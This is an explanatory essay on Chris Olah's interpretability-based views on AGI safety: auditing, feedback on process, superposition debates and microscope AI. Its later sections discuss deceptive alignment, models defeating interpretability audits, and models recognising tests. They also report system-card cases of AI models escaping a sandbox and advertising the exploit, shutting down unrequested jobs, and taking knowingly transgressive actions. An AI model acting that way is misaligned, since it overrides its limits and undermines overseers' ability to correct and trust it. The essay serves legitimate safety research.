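# Chris Olah's views on AGI safety and the microscope AI proposal

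## What did Chris Olah argue in 2019, and why did he expect models to stay readable?

Chris Olah is a machine-learning researcher who works on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. A neural network is a program made of many simple units, called neurons, joined by numerical connections, called weights. A training process, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them over many examples until the network performs well. Engineers mostly can't explain why the resulting weights work, and interpretability researchers try to find out by studying the weights themselves. In 2019 Olah led the Clarity team at OpenAI, which did this kind of work. He later co-founded Anthropic, where he heads interpretability research.

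Olah believed that interpretability could help make artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe. An AGI is an AI system that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. The fullest record of his reasons is *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) by Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher. Hubinger wrote it after long exchanges with Olah and warned at the top that everything in it was his interpretation of Olah's beliefs. Olah commented that it was "a pretty accurate description of my present views". He added that the credit for anything new belonged to a loose community around Distill, the online machine-learning journal he had founded, and that not everyone in that community shared his opinions on safety. The post is good evidence of Olah's position in late 2019 but weaker evidence of his exact wording. Hubinger usually marks the ideas that are his own.

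### Four routes to safer AI

Olah named four ways in which interpretability could help, and Hubinger gives them in Olah's order of importance:

1. Auditing: developers inspect a model before release, and discard it and try again if it has learned the wrong thing.
2. Deliberate design: researchers build models from an understanding of why earlier ones worked.
3. Feedback on process: developers train a model on how it reaches an answer as well as on the answer.
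4. Microscopes: people train a model to predict data and then look inside it to learn what it knows, instead of building an agent, a system that chooses and takes actions in pursuit of a goal.

Olah put most of his hopes on the first three, because he agreed with critics that microscopes would probably lose out to agents.

### The bet on deliberate design

Olah thought that machine-learning researchers in 2019 tried many techniques against benchmarks and kept whatever raised the score. He wanted them to work more like structural engineers. Someone who has only seen bridges built by piling up wood may not realise what could go wrong with a bigger one, but after watching an engineer analyse the loads, they would be alarmed by a bridge built without that analysis. Part of the benefit Olah expected was a similar change in what researchers considered normal. In 2019 they normally knew nothing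 about how their models worked inside, and he thought that if partial understanding became normal, they would start to be bothered by what they still didn't understand.

A field of this kind would put much of its effort into cataloguing what existing networks do. The Clarity team had already found one example. Many image networks detect left-facing and right-facing dogs separately, then combine the two detectors to recognise a dog facing either way. But academic careers depended on conference papers with record benchmark scores, which cataloguing does not produce. Olah meant Distill to help by publishing explanatory work in a journal that hiring committees would take seriously. He also hoped to recruit neuroscientists and systems biologists, who already knew how to trace circuits and pathways in living things.

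Olah accepted that understanding models might help people build stronger ones sooner. He thought the effect depended on whether design based on that understanding could beat automated methods such as neural architecture search, in which a program tries out many network layouts and keeps the best. If it could, AI would advance faster, but its builders would know far more about what they were building. Otherwise, deliberate design would bring neither benefit nor acceleration, though auditing would still be worthwhile. Olah expected the upside to outweigh the downside.

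One commenter objected that partial understanding might be enough to build a dangerous system but not enough to make it safe. Hubinger replied that evolution had reached general intelligence by blind search, so opaque methods could probably get there too, and a more transparent path would then be an improvement even if it were shorter. Olah's own defence was that principled design lagged so far behind trial and error that he expected interpretability to bring large benefits before it accelerated anything. He said he would be more cautious if that changed.

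Steven Byrnes, another commenter, thought the discussion mixed up two kinds of knowledge: understanding the weights and activity of a particular trained model, and understanding why a given combination of architecture, learning algorithm and settings suits a task. He thought knowledge of trained models helps safety a great deal, while knowledge of architectures helps capabilities a lot and safety only a little. He also expected the field to work out architectures by default, whereas close study of trained models needed people like Olah to keep pushing for it.

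Olah replied that many people expect understanding of a trained model to lead to better architectures. A typical experiment gives a researcher one or two bits of information, whether the score rose or fell, and looking inside the resulting model could give vastly more. In InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from Google, his team had found a cluster of neurons for curvature and three-dimensional geometry that all form in one place. Anyone who wanted a network with a better grasp of curvature might add neurons there. But while the team was thinking this through, someone else had added layers more or less at random, tried a dozen other tweaks and produced much better results. Olah had also asked researchers at leading groups what would make them care about interpretability, and almost all of them wanted concrete steps for improving their models. He concluded that the field would speed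 up once it could offer such steps, and that it would start to help capabilities at the same time. This leaves Byrnes's distinction sound in principle but hard to follow in practice, since most researchers would study trained models only to build stronger ones.

OpenAI has since tried something close to deliberate design. Its *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes networks with many more neurons than usual but only a few dozen connections per neuron, rather than thousands. For simple behaviours, the researchers found small circuits in them that people could follow and that were enough to produce the behaviour. This is encouraging for readability, but Olah's wager depends on whether networks designed to be understood can outperform others, which the result does not settle.

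### Networks as compiled code

All four routes assume that people can understand a large network in detail, and Olah knew he was more confident of this than many others in AI safety. He compared the task to reversing a compiler, which translates source code that programmers can read into machine instructions that they mostly cannot. He thought researchers could translate a network's weights into a program that was faithful to the network and that people could understand, though it might be as large as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. He based this on the observation that networks seem to learn meaningful features, which are properties of the input, such as a curve or a topic, that some part of the network represents. With enough labour, people could then inspect every neuron. Much other interpretability work sought only approximate accounts of what a network does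 in particular cases.

A colleague of Olah's on the Clarity team used a working definition of "faithful" in which a readable network can replace the original with no effect on final accuracy. The colleague explained that matching the original's outputs exactly is nearly impossible because computers round their arithmetic. The definition lets researchers round the weights and delete any that make no difference to accuracy. This seems too loose for safety work. A circuit that matters only in one rare situation could be deleted without changing the accuracy score, and an auditor would most want to examine rare situations.

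Olah's team published a more scientific statement of the premise in 2020, in *Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits*. *A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* summarizes its three claims, which are that features are the basic units of a network, that weights connect features into circuits which people can also study, and that similar features and circuits appear in different models. All three were speculative, and the evidence came from vision models. Olah thought it reasonable to doubt that the approach would carry over to language, planning or very large networks. He offered what he called a small consideration on the other side, that in 2013 many people had thought it impossible to really understand vision models too. He also admitted that the beauty of the partial answers drove him more than optimism did.

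### The readability curve

Olah thought that whether reverse compilation stays feasible as models grow depends on how readability changes with model strength. Simple models such as linear regression are easy to read, since each coefficient gives the weight of one input. Middling models are harder to read. His theory was that they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they fall back on confused ones that only roughly track the real thing. With more capacity, the concepts become crisper and the models easier to read again. He had seen this in image networks, where InceptionV1 was easier to interpret than AlexNet, a weaker predecessor. He expected readability to keep improving up to about human-level performance. Past that point, he expected models to still form crisp concepts, but increasingly alien ones, which would make the models harder to read.

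A reader asked where AlphaGo Zero, a Go program far stronger than any human player, would fall on the graph. In what he called wild speculation, Olah supposed that the program must have abstractions that human players lack, and he hoped that people could still learn them with effort. He pictured the graph's downward slope as made up of such concepts, which are extremely useful to anyone who masters them but take more and more work to master.

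Hubinger doubted the final drop in readability, which he thought came from assuming an unaided human reader. If the reader were instead an "amplified overseer", a person whose judgement AI systems extend, readability might level off at a high value or keep rising. This idea is Hubinger's, not Olah's, and its drawback is that people would have to trust the systems that do the explaining.

If the curve is right, interpretability remains useful up to AGI and perhaps a little beyond. Hubinger thought this would be valuable if AI improves gradually rather than in one leap. But the evidence for the curve was thin. AlexNet and InceptionV1 differ in both architecture and strength, so comparing them cannot show which difference made the concepts crisper.

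### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

The plan to read networks one neuron at a time soon ran into polysemantic neurons, which respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The best-known example, in InceptionV1, fired for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Most researchers came to explain such neurons with the hypothesis of superposition, in which networks represent more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons.

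Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives a toy example in which two neurons represent five concepts. Activity of 0.5 in the first neuron and 0 in the second means "dog", while 1 in the first and 0.5 in the second means "apple". Concepts can interfere with each other. If another concept is coded as 0.5 and 0.5, an input containing both it and a dog adds up to 1 and 0.5, which is the code for an apple. The scheme works only if concepts that interfere rarely appear together.

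If networks store features this way, labeling single neurons reveals very little. Researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, second models that re-express a network's activity as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. The method did well in 2023 on a language model with 512 neurons, but researchers later became less optimistic. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that by 2024 and 2025, different teams had produced different maps of the same model. A feature that seemed to mean "God" also fired on awe-inspiring text in general and on passages with no logical connection to God. Lie detectors and other tools built on such maps generally did no better than simpler methods.

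Olah's own tone also changed. In a 2024 remark quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, he raised the possibility that much of what is in a neural network is "effectively unobservable dark matter". That is much less hopeful than his 2019 view, because a decompiled program with a large share of its parts missing would not be faithful in any useful sense.

### Cammarata's reversal

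In October 2026 Nick Cammarata said that he and Olah had both misread the evidence. Cammarata had worked with Olah at OpenAI, co-written *Zoom In* and coined the term "microscope AI". He now works at Goodfire, an interpretability start-up. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), an informal essay that he labels a working hypothesis, he mainly argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1 and probably matters little elsewhere.

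Cammarata re-examined the cat-and-car neuron and concluded that it detects a single thing, a V shape. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The negative cases matter most, because a description that predicts what a neuron will ignore is harder to invent after the fact. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common. He also withdrew the interpretation of the circuit that *Zoom In* had used to introduce superposition. He and Olah had seen a car feature spread into a group of dog neurons and thought this stored the car so that later neurons could recover it. He now says no later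 neuron reads that combination.

Cammarata's retraining experiments bear on Olah's curve. When the two men first studied InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata kept the model's size and training data the same but applied architectural changes that researchers had since devised to help deep networks learn. He reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are now easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly legible at every size, though the smaller ones had coarser concepts, with one neuron for cars where a larger network has many for particular kinds of car. If other researchers confirm this, Olah was right that better networks are more readable but wrong about the cause. The confusion he expected in networks of middling capacity would have come from flawed architecture and weak tools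 rather than from the capacity itself.

For language models the evidence is rougher. Three figures have circulated:

| Model | Year | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 2023 | Neurons interpretable by the project's most generous measure | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2026 | Neurons with one main meaning, in a random sample of 500 | about 70% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2026 | Neuron poles with one main job | about 90% |

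These figures come from different tests, so they can't be read as a series. Zvi Mowshowitz warned readers of his newsletter, thezvi, that there had been no like-for-like jump from 1.7% to 90%. The first and last rows concern different models and count different things. A pole is the positive or negative end of a neuron's activity, so a neuron with one function at each end would count as two clean poles. The two GPT-2 XL figures share a model, but the early one came from an automated project using 2023 tools, and "one main meaning" is a different test from "interpretable". Sampling error isn't what makes the figures hard to compare, since a random sample of 500 has a margin of error of about four percentage points.

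Cammarata concedes most of this. He calls the Qwen audit preliminary and says the share depends on how much weak activity one includes and on what counts as one thing. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. He attributes most such cases to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts responding to related things during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He would have preferred to give no overall score, but kept one because early reviewers felt lost without it. He says he found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, but leaves the details to a technical companion paper, which had not yet appeared when IBTimes UK covered the dispute in *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped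 Prove AI*.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", as IBTimes UK quotes him. He thinks Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. His concern is fair, because a determined reader can find a theme in almost any collection. A sympathetic account in Hyperdimensional describes an invented neuron that fires for red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and ceramic tiles, all of which Italy produces. The example illustrates Cammarata's idea, but it also shows how easy it is to find a unifying label.

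Nanda's other objection would stand even if every label were correct. He doubts that anyone could guarantee a complete picture, because neurons act in combination. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that forms part of a plan to take over the world whenever it fires together with one for socks. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center put the understood share of the best models' inner workings below 0.01%, according to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Hilton's number and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right. In terms of reverse compilation, Cammarata may have found sensible names for most of the variables, but nobody has yet written out the program. Cammarata replies that each neuron a researcher understands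 narrows down what its neighbours can be doing, so the work gets easier as more neurons are understood. He also suggests that this might be most of what the field needs, but marks that idea as highly speculative.

Work by other teams gives some support to the narrower claim about neurons. Months before the essay, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons in a language model's MLP layers, a standard component of such models, give as sparse a description of its computation as sparse autoencoders do. That weakens the case for training a second model before studying the first. In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" both when the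 prompt concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it concerns who wrote the last of the four Gospels. The neuron fires on unrelated inputs but has the same effect on the output. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could pass this test and still do different jobs in different contexts, so the result does not confirm Cammarata's 90%. Shone and Dunlap did this work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Olah's company, but it is not a reply from Olah, and neither Hindustan Times nor IBTimes UK quotes one.

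The right-hand end of the curve, where concepts become alien, remains almost untested. The neurons Cammarata describes in large language models are odd but recognisably human in content. One tracks the sense of righteousness when a cheap purchase works better than an expensive one. But he can only describe the neurons he understands. If Qwen3-32B contains alien concepts, they are likely to be among the 2–4% of poles he lists as not yet understood, or among those whose labels fit less well than they seem to.

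## Can looking inside a model catch deception before it is released?

Auditing would change developers' work the least of Olah's four routes. They would train a model as they do anyway, then inspect it and decide whether to keep it. If the model was bad, they could discard it and train another, which Olah called a mulligan, the golf term for a free second shot. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* adds that developers should ideally audit as they build more capable systems, so that they discover problems well before release.

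In *Interpretability*, written in 2021 for the funder Open Philanthropy's call for research proposals, Olah argued that ordinary testing was not enough. Testing and human feedback should deal with problems that developers can anticipate or see in a model's behaviour, but he saw no comparable plan for problems that nobody has thought of. Engineers catch many of those in ordinary software by reading the code, and he wanted auditors to be able to read a network in the same way. His example was CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Researchers studying its neurons found some for religion, mental health, pregnancy and parental status, although most work on bias concentrates on a few categories such as race and gender. A neuron for Asian culture raised the probability of the phrase "I feel pressured". So inspection can turn up concerns that nobody was looking for, though the example doesn't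 show how many others the researchers missed.

The mulligan also depends on the next attempt turning out differently. If the same data and training method keep producing the same flaw, the new model will fail the audit too. Auditors therefore need to find out both what is wrong with a model and why.

### The auditing game

The Clarity team wanted tools that would catch problems reliably. It measured its progress with an exercise called the auditing game. One researcher secretly alters a network, for example so that it classifies images containing both dogs and cats as rifles. A second researcher, the auditor, receives only the altered network and has to work out what the first one changed. The auditor may use interpretability tools but may not look at cases where the network gives wrong answers.

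That rule makes the game a fair test of the tools. Anyone who saw a photograph of a dog and a cat labelled "rifle" would have most of the solution, but a developer preparing a release may never come across the one input that sets off a flaw. The fault in this example is also hard to find because it appears only when both animals are present. The network can recognise each one correctly on its own, so an auditor who checks the two detectors separately could find nothing wrong. Olah hoped that success in finding deliberately planted flaws would carry over to flaws that arise in training.

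Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher who later reviewed *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, wanted to know how well the auditors had done since. He also doubted that the team's method of inspecting weights and neurons by hand would scale. In 2021, Olah said that the largest circuit anyone had reverse engineered had about 50,000 parameters, many orders of magnitude fewer than a language model of the time. InceptionV1, the best-understood network, was about 30% reverse engineered by neuron count. Olah hoped that large networks would have parts that auditors could examine separately. In his hypothetical example of success, researchers find that 0.1% of a model handles social reasoning and that any deliberate attempt to mislead people would show up there.

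Polysemantic neurons make a model harder to audit. If a neuron for "female" excites one for "nurse" and inhibits one for "doctor", an auditor will probably conclude that the model is biased. Olah asked what the auditor should make of a neuron for wheels, females and trees that excites another for cars, nurses and waterfalls. If Cammarata is right that such neurons are rarer than people thought, this is a smaller obstacle.

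### Models that work against the audit

According to the 2019 post, auditing would help as long as the model isn't actively trying to deceive the interpretability tools. In that case, Olah expected it to help a good deal with proxy alignment, in which a model pursues something that matched the intended goal in training but can diverge from it later. For example, a model meant to give people accurate answers might learn to give answers that please them, and it would have no reason to hide this from an auditor.

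A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training and tests because doing so serves a different, hidden goal. If it understands that developers will inspect it and discard it if they find the wrong goal, it has a reason to make the inspection fail. It is unclear how well it could do so, since a model can't simply rewrite its own weights.

In 2020 Hubinger thought it quite plausible that checks before release would catch proxy alignment but unlikely that they would catch deceptive alignment. He expected it to be very difficult to build tools that work on a model trying to trick them. He preferred to make the checks part of training, so that deception never arises. One of his suggestions was to check that the model is "myopic", a simpler property that rules deception out. A myopic model, in his sense, chooses each output by a fixed standard without considering what it will lead to, so it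 should never conclude that deceiving someone is a good strategy. He admitted that nobody yet knew how easy myopia would be to verify.

A made-up example shows what auditing can do in the meantime. Suppose that half of all training runs produce a sound model, 45% produce one with a flaw that the tools can detect, and 5% produce a deceptive one that passes the audit. A developer who releases the first model without an audit has a 50% chance of releasing a bad one. A developer who keeps retraining until a model passes has about a 9% chance, because 5 of every 55 models that pass are deceptive. Auditing greatly reduces the overall risk, but it raises the chance of releasing a deceptive model from 5% to 9%, and the developer can now cite a clean audit as evidence that the model is safe.

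Ben Pace, another commenter on the 2019 post, argued that security does not improve incrementally with transparency. In his view, it is typically very hard to secure a codebase that was not built with security in mind, even for someone who can read it. His argument is strongest for deceptive models, because an opponent looks for any remaining gap.

Auditors would also have to decide what counts as deception inside a network. Olah suggested two definitions in 2021. Under the weaker one, a model deceives if it internally represents a statement as false and produces it anyway. The stronger one also requires the model to represent another participant in the conversation and aim to persuade them that the statement is true. A model writing a villain's dialogue could meet the weaker definition without deceiving anyone, so an auditor would need evidence that the model meets the stronger one, which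 is harder to get.

### Feedback on process

Olah's third route is to inspect a model during training and reward it for how it reaches its answers as well as for the answers. He compared this to asking students to show their work. Olah, Satyanarayan, Johnson and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* that nearly all their techniques were differentiable. This means the training process can calculate how a small change to any weight would alter what a technique displays, and can adjust the weights until the display looks better.

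They wanted this because feedback on a model's answers can miss important faults. A model may discriminate too subtly for a human evaluator to notice, or it may make decisions in a way that has bad consequences that never appear in the training problems. They wrote that feedback on the process could train models to make decisions "for the right reasons".

The article warned that a developer who trains a model to look right in an interface may end up with a model that fools the interface. This can happen even if the model has no intention to deceive. Training rewards any change that improves the display, and moving bad reasoning to somewhere the tool doesn't look improves the display as much as removing it does. The article concluded that this kind of training puts interpretability techniques "in the middle of an adversarial setting", and it conceded that some were already unreliable without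 an adversary.

Hubinger's preferred checks carry the same risk. He acknowledged in 2020 that a model trained to satisfy an overseer could learn to obscure its workings and pass without having the property the overseer wanted. If developers inspect a model only after training, it may already be deceptive, but if they train it against the inspection, passing is weaker evidence that it isn't. They could reserve some tools for the final audit, though these may miss similar problems if they rest on similar assumptions to the tools used in training.

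Wei Dai, who also commented on the 2019 post, objected on more practical grounds. He thought that combining machine learning, reverse compilation and feedback on process seemed to amount to "programming by nudging", a very inefficient way to write a program. The Clarity team was working on model diffing, which might reduce the labour. It compares two models, or two stages of the same model's training, and identifies what has changed at the level of concepts. Auditors could then concentrate on the differences, as software engineers do when they review a change to existing code. If model diffing is used only for inspection, it also doesn't train the model to look good.

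### The game moves to language models

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published by Anthropic researchers in March 2025, moved the auditing game from image networks to a language model. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second model that scores answers in place of a human judge. Reward models make systematic mistakes. The researchers taught a language model about a set of supposed mistakes, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of them. It also exploited others that training had never rewarded. Its planted objective was, roughly, to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly.

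Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three of them could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only prompt the model and read its replies, and it failed. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to draw out odd behaviour. The exercise was a success for auditing but a weaker one for interpretability, because every successful team could search the data and it is unclear how far the internal tools alone would have taken them. An auditor of a real model may also have far more data to search and no assurance that there is anything to find.

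A newer technique from Anthropic gives a better idea of what internal evidence adds. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, published in May 2026, describes how to turn a model's activations, the numbers its neurons produce as it works, into ordinary English. One language model describes an activation, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The researchers train the two models together to make the rebuilt numbers match the originals as closely as possible, so the description must contain a lot of information about them.

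The researchers gave the method to AI agents that were investigating an intentionally misaligned model. *Natural Language Autoencoders*, an unsigned set of notes on the work, reports that agents without access to the model's training data uncovered its hidden motivation 12–15% of the time with the method and less than 3% of the time without it. The internal evidence helped a lot, but the agents still failed in at least 85% of attempts. Running more of them would help only up to a point. If each attempt had an independent 12% chance of success, at least one of twenty would succeed about 92% of the time. But attempts that use the same tool on the same model are unlikely to be independent, and the developer would still have to recognise the right answer among twenty reports.

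### Internal evidence in 2026 audits

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In one test, the model learned that an engineer called Kyle planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him and gave an ethical reason. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that Opus 4.6 never mentioned in its visible reasoning that this might be a test, but the autoencoders' descriptions of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

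The same pattern appeared across other evaluations. In 10 of 16, the descriptions indicated more than 5% of the time that the model recognised a test, while in most of the 16 the model almost never said so. Behavioural testing had largely missed this. It matters because models can behave differently when they think they are being tested. The Decoder also describes a 2025 study in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, altered the written reasoning of OpenAI models. When the researchers removed signs that the model suspected a test, it took covert actions more often, and when they added such signs, it took fewer. Opus 4.6's refusal to blackmail Kyle is therefore weaker evidence of good character than it first seems, although the activations don't show that it would have blackmailed a real person.

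The descriptions need checking. *Natural Language Autoencoders* lists invented details among the method's limitations. A language model writes the descriptions, so it could also be adding its own suspicion that a scenario is a test. The Kyle story does read like a test, and the describing model might infer this from the content of the activation even if Opus 4.6 had not. One comparison in the notes is reassuring, because the method found test recognition on 26% of problems from a coding benchmark but in less than 1% of real use. This rules out a describing model that reports tests everywhere, but the model could still be recognising what tests usually look like. The researchers say they corroborated their audit findings with independent methods, which is the right response to these limitations.

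In Anthropic's later audits, internal evidence mostly helped interpret misbehaviour that people had already seen. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report on its abilities and safety tests, describes earlier versions of the model that escaped a restricted environment and then advertised the exploit on public websites. An earlier version that was asked to end a single evaluation job shut down others as well. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, recounts that interpretability tools also picked out features related to concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic says that Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to serve a user's goals, and that its internals indicate it is aware at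 the time that these actions are transgressive.

That helps a developer decide what to fix. Clearer instructions may help a model that doesn't know an action is forbidden, but they may not be enough for one that knows and goes ahead. This still falls short of what Olah described in 2019, because auditors found these faults by watching what the models did. The discovery that Opus 4.6 recognised tests comes closer, since the model's behaviour had barely revealed this, but recognising a test is not in itself a dangerous goal.

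### What an audit would have to establish

Olah's ambitions for auditing have gone beyond finding particular flaws. His *Interpretability Dreams* (2023) says that safety researchers want to be able to claim that "a model will never lie" or never manipulate people. Machine learning rarely supports such claims, because it usually measures average performance over a known range of inputs, while "never" includes the worst case and inputs unlike any the model has met. Olah thought that a complete list of a model's features might make such a claim possible, because researchers could go through the list and in some sense cover everything the model can do. He called the idea vague and highly speculative. A year later he remarked that much of a network may be unobservable, which makes the idea look more remote, since a list with unknown gaps can't show that a model will never lie.

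The same essay explains that he preferred to build up from small parts rather than search a network for the thing an auditor fears, because it is easy to find illusory evidence for a plausible guess. One common search tool is the linear probe. In the simple version that Astral Codex Ten describes, a researcher averages a model's activity over many contexts involving cats and treats the resulting pattern as the model's direction for "cat". Olah pointed out that an image network has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes in the layers before it has one for dog heads. A probe trained on those earlier layers will seem to find a dog detector, because those features together predict a dog very well. A probe for lying could go wrong in the same way, by picking up something that usually accompanies lies in the examples but is absent from the lies an auditor needs to catch.

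Olah also had reservations about using AI for auditing, though he thought it might be necessary to keep up with AI progress. As with Hubinger's amplified overseer, people would have to trust the model doing the auditing. He accepted that there might be clever ways around this, but worried that many of them would make interpretability fail in the same situations as other safety methods, when part of its value is that it fails in different ones. Auditors who use natural language autoencoders are now in roughly this position, because one language model writes the descriptions and another checks them. Olah suggested a compromise in which AI speeds up the research and people verify the important parts. In an audit like that of Opus 4.6, people would confirm from the activations that the model had recognised a test, without relying on another model's description of them.

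## What is microscope AI, and can knowledge be read out of a model?

In Olah's fourth route, microscope AI, people would use only the knowledge inside a model, so nobody would need it to answer a question or take an action. Developers audit a model, by contrast, because they intend to put it to work.

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) describes microscope AI as a procedure. Developers train a model to predict a body of data, then use interpretability tools to check that it does no optimization, meaning that it does not search for the action or plan that best achieves some objective. If it does, they stop. Otherwise, they use the tools to work out what the model has learned about the data, and people use that knowledge when making decisions. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* also allows the insights to guide action "in some automated way". This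 loses some of the safety, because the automated system would need its own safeguards.

### Microscopes and oracles

People use a tool or oracle AI for its answers. Olah used Google Translate to explain how a microscope differs. Someone who types in a French sentence and reads the English version is using the system as an oracle. A microscope would be an interface to all the linguistic knowledge the system gained by learning to translate, which a linguist could study without translating anything. The same network could be used in both ways.

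The idea of microscope AI predates the name, which came from Cammarata. In an earlier essay, "Visualizing Representations: Deep Learning and Human Beings", Olah compared pictures of a network's internals to the view through a telescope. An astronomer learns something about the telescope by using it, but the remarkable discoveries are about the stars. He thought that people could likewise learn at least as much about the data from these pictures as about the network, and wrote that "understanding your model has to imply understanding the data it works on". He later said that microscope AI owed a great deal to Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen, who had discussed similar ideas in a Distill article on using AI to augment human intelligence.

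The essay was about learning from a network what its data contain. The 2019 post went further and proposed learning about the world this way. Knowing what the data contain may not be enough for that, because observations can show that two things occur together without showing whether one causes the other.

### The safety argument

Olah believed that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the results of its actions, carries a much wider range of accident risks than training a model to predict. Byrnes thought, more specifically, that the benefit of a microscope comes from the AI not modeling the consequences of its own outputs. A system that never models how people will react to an output can't choose one in order to manipulate or deceive them.

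No agent can have this property, since even a robot vacuum cleaner has to model what its motor commands will do. An oracle might or might not have it. Byrnes contrasted his view with that of the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who pictured an oracle that picks whichever answer will make the user's beliefs most accurate. Such an oracle would need to predict how each answer would change the user's mind. Byrnes wanted people to build the interface separately from the training process, so that training never rewards the model for its effect on a reader. Hubinger replied that this was exactly what he hoped to get from myopia.

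A commenter, Gurkenglas, gave a simpler reason for optimism: an oracle needs some incentive to give useful answers, whereas a microscope "cannot help but understand". Olah called this eloquent and said it matched his own reasons. But another commenter, Ofer, pointed out that a microscope also has to be trained. Training a model to predict the next word in a text also pushes it to give useful answers, namely correct next words. In Ofer's view, the model is a microscope only because of how people use it after training, so they would still need a safe training method.

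This objection seems right to me as far as it goes, because deciding not to act on a model's outputs comes too late to affect what training produces.

The discussion also raised the more exotic worry that a large enough training run could be dangerous even on a computer connected to nothing, because the model might manipulate the researchers who inspect it. Byrnes half-jokingly proposed training the model under encryption in an underground bunker, then cutting the power before digging it up to look inside. He thought an ambitious misaligned system could still leave traps on its hard drive. Gurkenglas suggested training on an abstract game so that the model would learn nothing about people. Byrnes replied that this might be safer but would make the model far less useful, since it would contain no knowledge of what causes Alzheimer's disease.

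Hubinger raised a problem with the check for optimization. A model that can answer "what is the best action for this agent in this situation?" probably has to run some kind of search to find the answer. A model that predicts a strong chess player's moves, for instance, has to be good at finding strong moves. Developers would have to exclude such questions, find a way for the model to estimate the answers without optimizing, or show that the optimization is safe. Hubinger considered it an open question whether anyone can draw a sensible line between modelling and optimizing. If someone can, the tools must also detect optimization before the model becomes deceptive and hides it.

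He also cited AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's argument that the universal prior could be malign. The universal prior is an idealised way of predicting that considers every program that could have generated the data and gives simpler programs more weight. Hubinger inferred from Christiano's argument that perfect prediction might involve deceptive optimization. But no computer can run the universal prior, and Hubinger accepted that realistic approximations might be completely fine. The problem with questions about the best action is more pressing, because it arises in models that people can build.

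Some protection would remain even if the check failed, because a model whose outputs nobody uses has few ways to do harm. The main one is misleading the people who inspect it.

### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

Chess is a good test of whether people can learn something new from a network's internals. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned to play at a superhuman level without any human chess knowledge. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many strong correspondences between its internal representations and human chess concepts. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero had learned but people didn't know.

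The researchers first checked that there was something to find. They ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and counted how many independent directions the network's activity spanned in each layer. In two late layers, AlphaZero's games spanned more directions than the grandmasters' games did. The positions themselves could not explain this, because AlphaZero's spanned fewer directions than the grandmasters' before they entered the network. The researchers acknowledge that the count is only a rough proxy for the number of concepts, but they used it to choose which layers to search.

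AlphaZero explores possible continuations before it moves. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with one it rated worse, and looked for a vector *v*, a list of weights on the neurons in a layer. If *z* is the activity of those neurons, the score *v · z* should be higher along the preferred continuation than the worse one at each step. For plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, they reversed the comparison. They kept the sum of the absolute weights as small as possible, which sets many weights to zero and favours simple concepts. To reduce noise, they added worse continuations that branched off at later moves, and they ignored pairs that AlphaZero valued about equally.

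A vector can meet these conditions and still be useless or already familiar to people. The researchers therefore kept only vectors that passed two filters:

- **Teachability:** another AI agent that did not know the concept had to improve faster on relevant positions after seeing examples of it.
- **Novelty:** the vector had to contain information found in the representations of AlphaZero's games but missing from those of human games.

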